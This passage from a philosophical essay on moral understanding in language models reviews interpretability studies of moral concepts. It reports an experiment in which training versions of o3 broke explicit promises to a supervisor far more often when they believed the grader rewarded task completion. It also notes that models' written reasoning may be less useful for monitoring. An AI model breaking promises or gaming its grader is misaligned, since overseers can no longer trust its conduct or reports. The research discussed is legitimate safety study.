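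The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed before the test began. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it could keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the work.

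They did this with versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in one training run. The run aimed at improving the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. The figures below show how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
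|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two copies shows how much the model's good conduct depended on what it thought would score well. A tester who had seen only the late copy that broke 9 per cent of its promises would have missed this and thought it fairly trustworthy. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and left out the grader, training made little difference. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to the invented documents in general.

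This is about as close as anyone has come to testing how Kant's merchant treats a traveller when no one else is there. But the experiment separates motives better than it separates understanding from imitation. The late version often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict between what the grader would reward and what the developers wanted. It may have known that it was breaking a promise, and an agent can understand what honesty requires without caring about it. Good conduct is still better evidence of understanding if it has survived this test, because we can then rule out one of the other explanations.

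Researchers could adapt the method to test understanding more directly. They could teach one copy of a model that medical authorities now approve of washing patients against their will, and another that the authorities condemn it, while keeping everything else about patients the same. The two copies would give opposite advice if the model only deferred to authority. A model that understood why a refusal matters might become a little less confident, but it should mostly give the same advice and be able to say what the authorities had overlooked.

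They could then teach a third copy that a new drug makes patients say "no" when they mean "yes". This belief does affect why refusals matter, so a model that understood the reason should change its advice for patients taking the drug and for no one else. A model that had only memorised a rule about refusals might not change its advice at all. Like the tests with Harold's name and the bleach, this one checks whether the answer changes only when it should.

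No one can rewrite a carer's beliefs in this way, but something similar happens if she moves from a good ward to the callous one. Her new colleagues walk in on patients without knocking and laugh at her because she knocks. If she still knocks a year later, that is better evidence that she understands why it matters than ten years of knocking on a ward where everyone did. She might only be stubborn, but then she would probably also knock at a deaf patient's door and walk straight in when he didn't answer.

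## Can looking inside an agent settle what its behaviour leaves open?

A supervisor who suspects that the carer knocks only out of stubbornness could wait until a deaf patient arrives. If he could see inside her head, he might not have to wait. He might find that a closed door triggers the knock directly, or that she knocks because she thinks somebody behind the door may not want to be seen. She might knock at the same doors this week either way, but only thinking about the person behind the door looks like responding to a moral reason.

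A language model is a computer program, so researchers who have a copy can record every number it computes, change some of them and run the same sentence again. Nobody can examine a carer's brain this closely. Looking inside Block's lookup table would be enough to show that it only retrieves stored answers. A language model is harder to interpret because it contains billions of numbers that nobody chose or labelled.

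### Three ways of looking inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's internal activity. In one small model, each list contains 2,048 numbers. The model uses the final list to assign a probability to each possible next token.

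A probe is a simple program for detecting a concept from this activity. To build one for refusals, a researcher would run the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the patient refuses or agrees. The probe learns to weight the numbers so that their sum is high for refusals and low for agreements. If the sum also sorts new sentences correctly, the activity carries information about refusals.

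A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate a model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a large collection. Researchers name each feature by looking at which texts activate it strongly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures.

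Researchers can also change the activity to see whether the answer changes. They can remove a pattern, strengthen it, or copy it from one sentence into another. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Only an intervention can show that a model uses a piece of information. Millière and Buckner distinguish between an internal state that carries information and one whose information also guides what the system does. Mud on a carer's shoes carries the information that it has rained, but she may close the windows without looking at her shoes. Similarly, the information that a probe finds, or that a feature with a convincing name carries, might not guide what the model does. In an experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased a model's information about whether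 nouns were singular or plural, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with them, so it must have been using that information.

How researchers intervene also matters. Removing a pattern tests whether the model was relying on it, while adding one tests only whether it can affect the answer. Giving a carer brandy would change how she talked to patients, but it wouldn't show that brandy explains how she usually talks to them.

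### Moral content, judgement in general, or the word "morally"?

Given the phrase "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a language model may assign a higher probability to "justified" than to "wrong" as the next word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that the parts of the model that produce this difference might be responding to the moral content, to any phrase that calls for a judgement of someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally".

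To find out, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a word or two. Five people who didn't know the researchers' labels judged which version of each pair was better and by what standard. The researchers kept 227 pairs:

| Standard | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
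| Manners | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges of a mansion | Hacking the hedges of a mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| None (nobody's conduct) | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought | 40 |

They showed 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, two versions of the pairs, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". A part of a model that responds to moral content should matter more for the crying child than for the tent, while one that responds only to the word "morally" should matter little when that word is missing.

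The researchers focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the phrase about mocking the child, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for the phrase about comforting the child. Then they measured how far this moved the model's answer towards approval.

Comparing the raw sizes of these effects would have been badly misleading. In an earlier comparison between moral phrases and phrases about things such as the weather, 442 of the 512 heads in one small model had a significantly larger effect on the moral phrases. But almost every head had a larger effect on those phrases, so this was weak evidence that any particular head was specialised for morality. The researchers therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect, and used the new pairs to test the ten heads in each model that had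 looked most moral.

These heads were not specifically moral. With the word "morally" included, their share for moral pairs was the same as their share for pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The heads responded to more than the word itself, since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

The models also relied on these heads. On 400 short scenarios written by other researchers, removing the heads typically cut the difference between a model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for removing ten random heads. The heads may not even be specific to conduct, because without the word "morally", their share was the same for events such as winning or losing a raffle as for pairs about prudence or manners.

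Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated moral phrases from neutral ones. When they added "morally" to phrases like the one about the harvest, these features were 70 to 99 per cent as active as they were on moral phrases. When they removed the word from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of what it had been. The features were mostly detecting the word, so it would have been a mistake to call them moral concepts. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the better and worse phrases, so they may have missed features that respond to moral content.

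The models had information about which phrases were moral. When they had to complete "is a matter of" after a few examples, they favoured the same standard as the human judges 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five standards. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing or swapping the internal pattern for moral words weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all. The models therefore seem to judge mockery and bad manners with largely the same mechanisms, and only a little of the moral verdict depends on information that the matter is moral.

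The lack of a special moral mechanism doesn't show that an agent can't understand morality. A carer presumably uses the same memory and attention to judge a theft and a badly made bed. If Sackris is right, people have no separate ability for moral judgement.

For understanding, it matters more which facts the verdict depends on. The ten heads attend more than average to the words that differ within a pair, but a model could do that just because it had learned that "mocking" is a bad word. Liga and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing cases that differ only in who might get hurt, such as driving off without fastening your child's seat belt rather than your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, the models distinguished right from wrong more sharply when someone else was at risk, and in none was the distinction less sharp.

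A more direct experiment would change only a model's internal information about whether a patient minds being washed, and keep the sentence the model reads the same. If the model's verdict changed, that would be evidence that it was responding to what makes the washing wrong.

The study also leaves out much of what we expect from someone who understands morality. It uses short phrases and measures the probability of words like "good" and "wrong", not explanations or advice. Its models are also far smaller than the leading ones. Even a simple change of format changed the results. When the models chose between options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models.

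### Can a model tell one moral concern from another?

Understanding why something is bad takes more than knowing that it is bad. According to Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped to develop, people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. An agent that couldn't tell these apart could hardly understand why it was difficult for the carer to report a friend who handled patients roughly.

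Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern, and as many about breaches of social convention. They obtained a pattern for each concern by subtracting a model's average activity on one group of scenarios from its average on another. They checked whether they could use these patterns to identify Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

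Seven of the models had been trained only to predict text, with no later training as assistants. In all seven, every pattern did better than chance, although the reported lower limit is 55 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Models can apparently learn these distinctions from text alone.

The researchers also added the patterns to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the amount added, so the patterns can affect what a model says about morality. But the questionnaire mainly measures how strongly a model endorses a concern. Making a carer agree more strongly that compassion matters wouldn't help her notice that a man had pulled up his blanket. Adding the patterns also changed the models' answers about political ideology, so the patterns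 may affect a general outlook more than a grasp of particular reasons.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral concerns, including liberty, in three OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two probes that read the same pattern have a similarity of 1, and two that read unrelated patterns have a similarity of 0. In the smallest model, the average similarity was 0.26 between the moral probes, compared with 0.013 for probes of non-moral properties such as tense and topic. The moral concerns therefore seem to be distinct but related. However, what they share may be emotional rather than moral, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not having tested this.

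The same study used 300 dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as one about a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. For a typical kind of dilemma, both concerns contributed about equally to the pattern. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the models represent the conflict before resolving it. But the two concerns together accounted for only about 12 per cent of the pattern. Much of the rest may reflect style, since the dilemmas read like little stories, unlike the other sentences. A model could also represent both concerns without appreciating the nurse's difficulty, just as a library catalogue could list her story under both "care" and "authority" without appreciating it.

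These results need careful controls because the methods can find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

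Reblitz-Richardson's probes did pass one check of this kind. They were right 51 per cent of the time, about chance, before the model had learned anything, and at least 96 per cent of the time later in its training.

### Which mechanism would count as understanding?

Suppose that researchers had a complete diagram of what happens in the carer's brain when a patient says no. People with different accounts of moral understanding would look for different things in it:

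- Someone who accepts Hills's account would ask whether the process that makes the carer stop also helps her explain why she stopped and judge similar cases.
- Someone who accepts Sliwa's account would ask how much the carer knows about what would make it wrong to go on.
- Someone who accepts Dishaw's account would ask whether the refusal itself affects her decision, or only the manual's entry on refusals.
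- A sentimentalist would ask whether any part of the diagram shows her feeling something.

Nothing in the diagram would settle which account was right. Beckmann and Queloz accept this point about language models, although they think some models do understand things. They argue that discoveries about mechanisms make it hard to dismiss models as mere imitators, but only if we interpret those discoveries with a theory of understanding.

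Even the simpler claim that a pattern represents cruelty needs a theory of representation. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally, in the same way, to bees. We could say that the response means "fly" and is sometimes mistaken, or that it means "fly or bee" and is always correct. We face the same choice if a pattern in a model responds to both cruelty and surgery. Philosophers usually choose by asking what the response is for, which might depend on how evolution or training selected it.

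Beckmann and Queloz's own theory is that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They describe a hierarchy with three levels, which we can apply to a patient who doesn't want a wash:

1. Conceptual understanding: the agent uses the same internal pattern whether a patient says "no", pushes a hand away or pulls up his blanket.
2. Understanding the state of the world: the agent connects that pattern to this particular man, and updates the connection if he changes his mind.
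3. Principled understanding: the agent has a compact mechanism that connects many cases, instead of a separate memory of each.

The third level would distinguish an agent from the lookup table. Beckmann and Queloz mention networks that seem to only memorise their examples for a long time, then suddenly start to handle new ones, usually becoming simpler inside when they do. But the studies of moral concepts mostly concern the first level. They show that models group moral cases together, and sometimes that these groupings affect the answers, but they don't identify a principle that connects one refusal with another.

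A compact mechanism may also be the wrong thing to look for in testing for moral understanding. If McDowell is right that nobody can reduce a kind person's knowledge to principles, the mechanism behind good judgement may be sprawling. But a bad rule can be very compact, such as "do whatever brings the fewest complaints". A test for moral understanding would have to find out whether the mechanism connects cases by what makes the actions right, and we can judge that only if we already know something about what makes actions right.

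Beckmann and Queloz add that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in the same model, so it may be better to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer than whether the model understands in general. A carer, too, may understand exactly why promises matter and still consult the manual about refusals.

### How much of a model can anyone explain?

Nobody has anything like a complete diagram of a large model. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that he and his colleagues studied a set of tiny networks, and the largest one they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters, but failed. The smallest models in Liga and colleagues' study have about a billion.

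Two leading research teams have turned away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 to work on more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that we can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is correct, we would still need to learn how those neurons jointly produce a verdict about a lie.

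An incomplete explanation can still be useful. If Sara's colleagues found a hidden earpiece, they would learn where her good decisions came from without knowing anything about her brain. Such discoveries are better at casting doubt on understanding than at establishing it, because finding no earpiece would still leave many other explanations for her good record.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is much easier to read than their internal workings, but it may not show what drives the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring it than an earlier model's was. Written reasoning is also an output, so a model can learn to imitate good reasoning just as it can learn to imitate good verdicts.

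### Nobody inspects a carer's brain

A behaviourist could object that we don't need to look inside a machine to credit it with moral understanding, because we credit our colleagues with it without looking inside their heads.

One answer is that what we found inside an agent could matter, but we don't look because it would be difficult and we would learn little. We would change our minds about Sara if we found the earpiece. The behaviourist can reply that the earpiece matters only because we learn from it that she would be helpless if it failed.

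This is a good reply, and it gives a defender of the equivalence hypothesis a reason to look inside. The hypothesis concerns what an agent would do in situations that nobody has observed. A mechanic who sees a worn brake cable can tell something about how the car would behave on a hill it has never been down. If researchers found that a model's objection to washing an unwilling patient depended on the word "refuses", they could predict that the model would not object when a patient showed his unwillingness only by pulling up his blanket. Inspection would then be another way to learn about an agent's dispositions, and a defender could accept the evidence without agreeing that understanding is anything more than reliable right conduct.

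The reply doesn't work for agents that would behave identically in every situation. If neither the earpiece nor Sara's adviser could ever fail, finding the earpiece would not change any prediction about what she would do. Most people would still think they had learned something about how much she understood. A strict behaviourist has to say they hadn't, and examining the earpiece more closely could not prove him wrong, because he already agrees about how it works.
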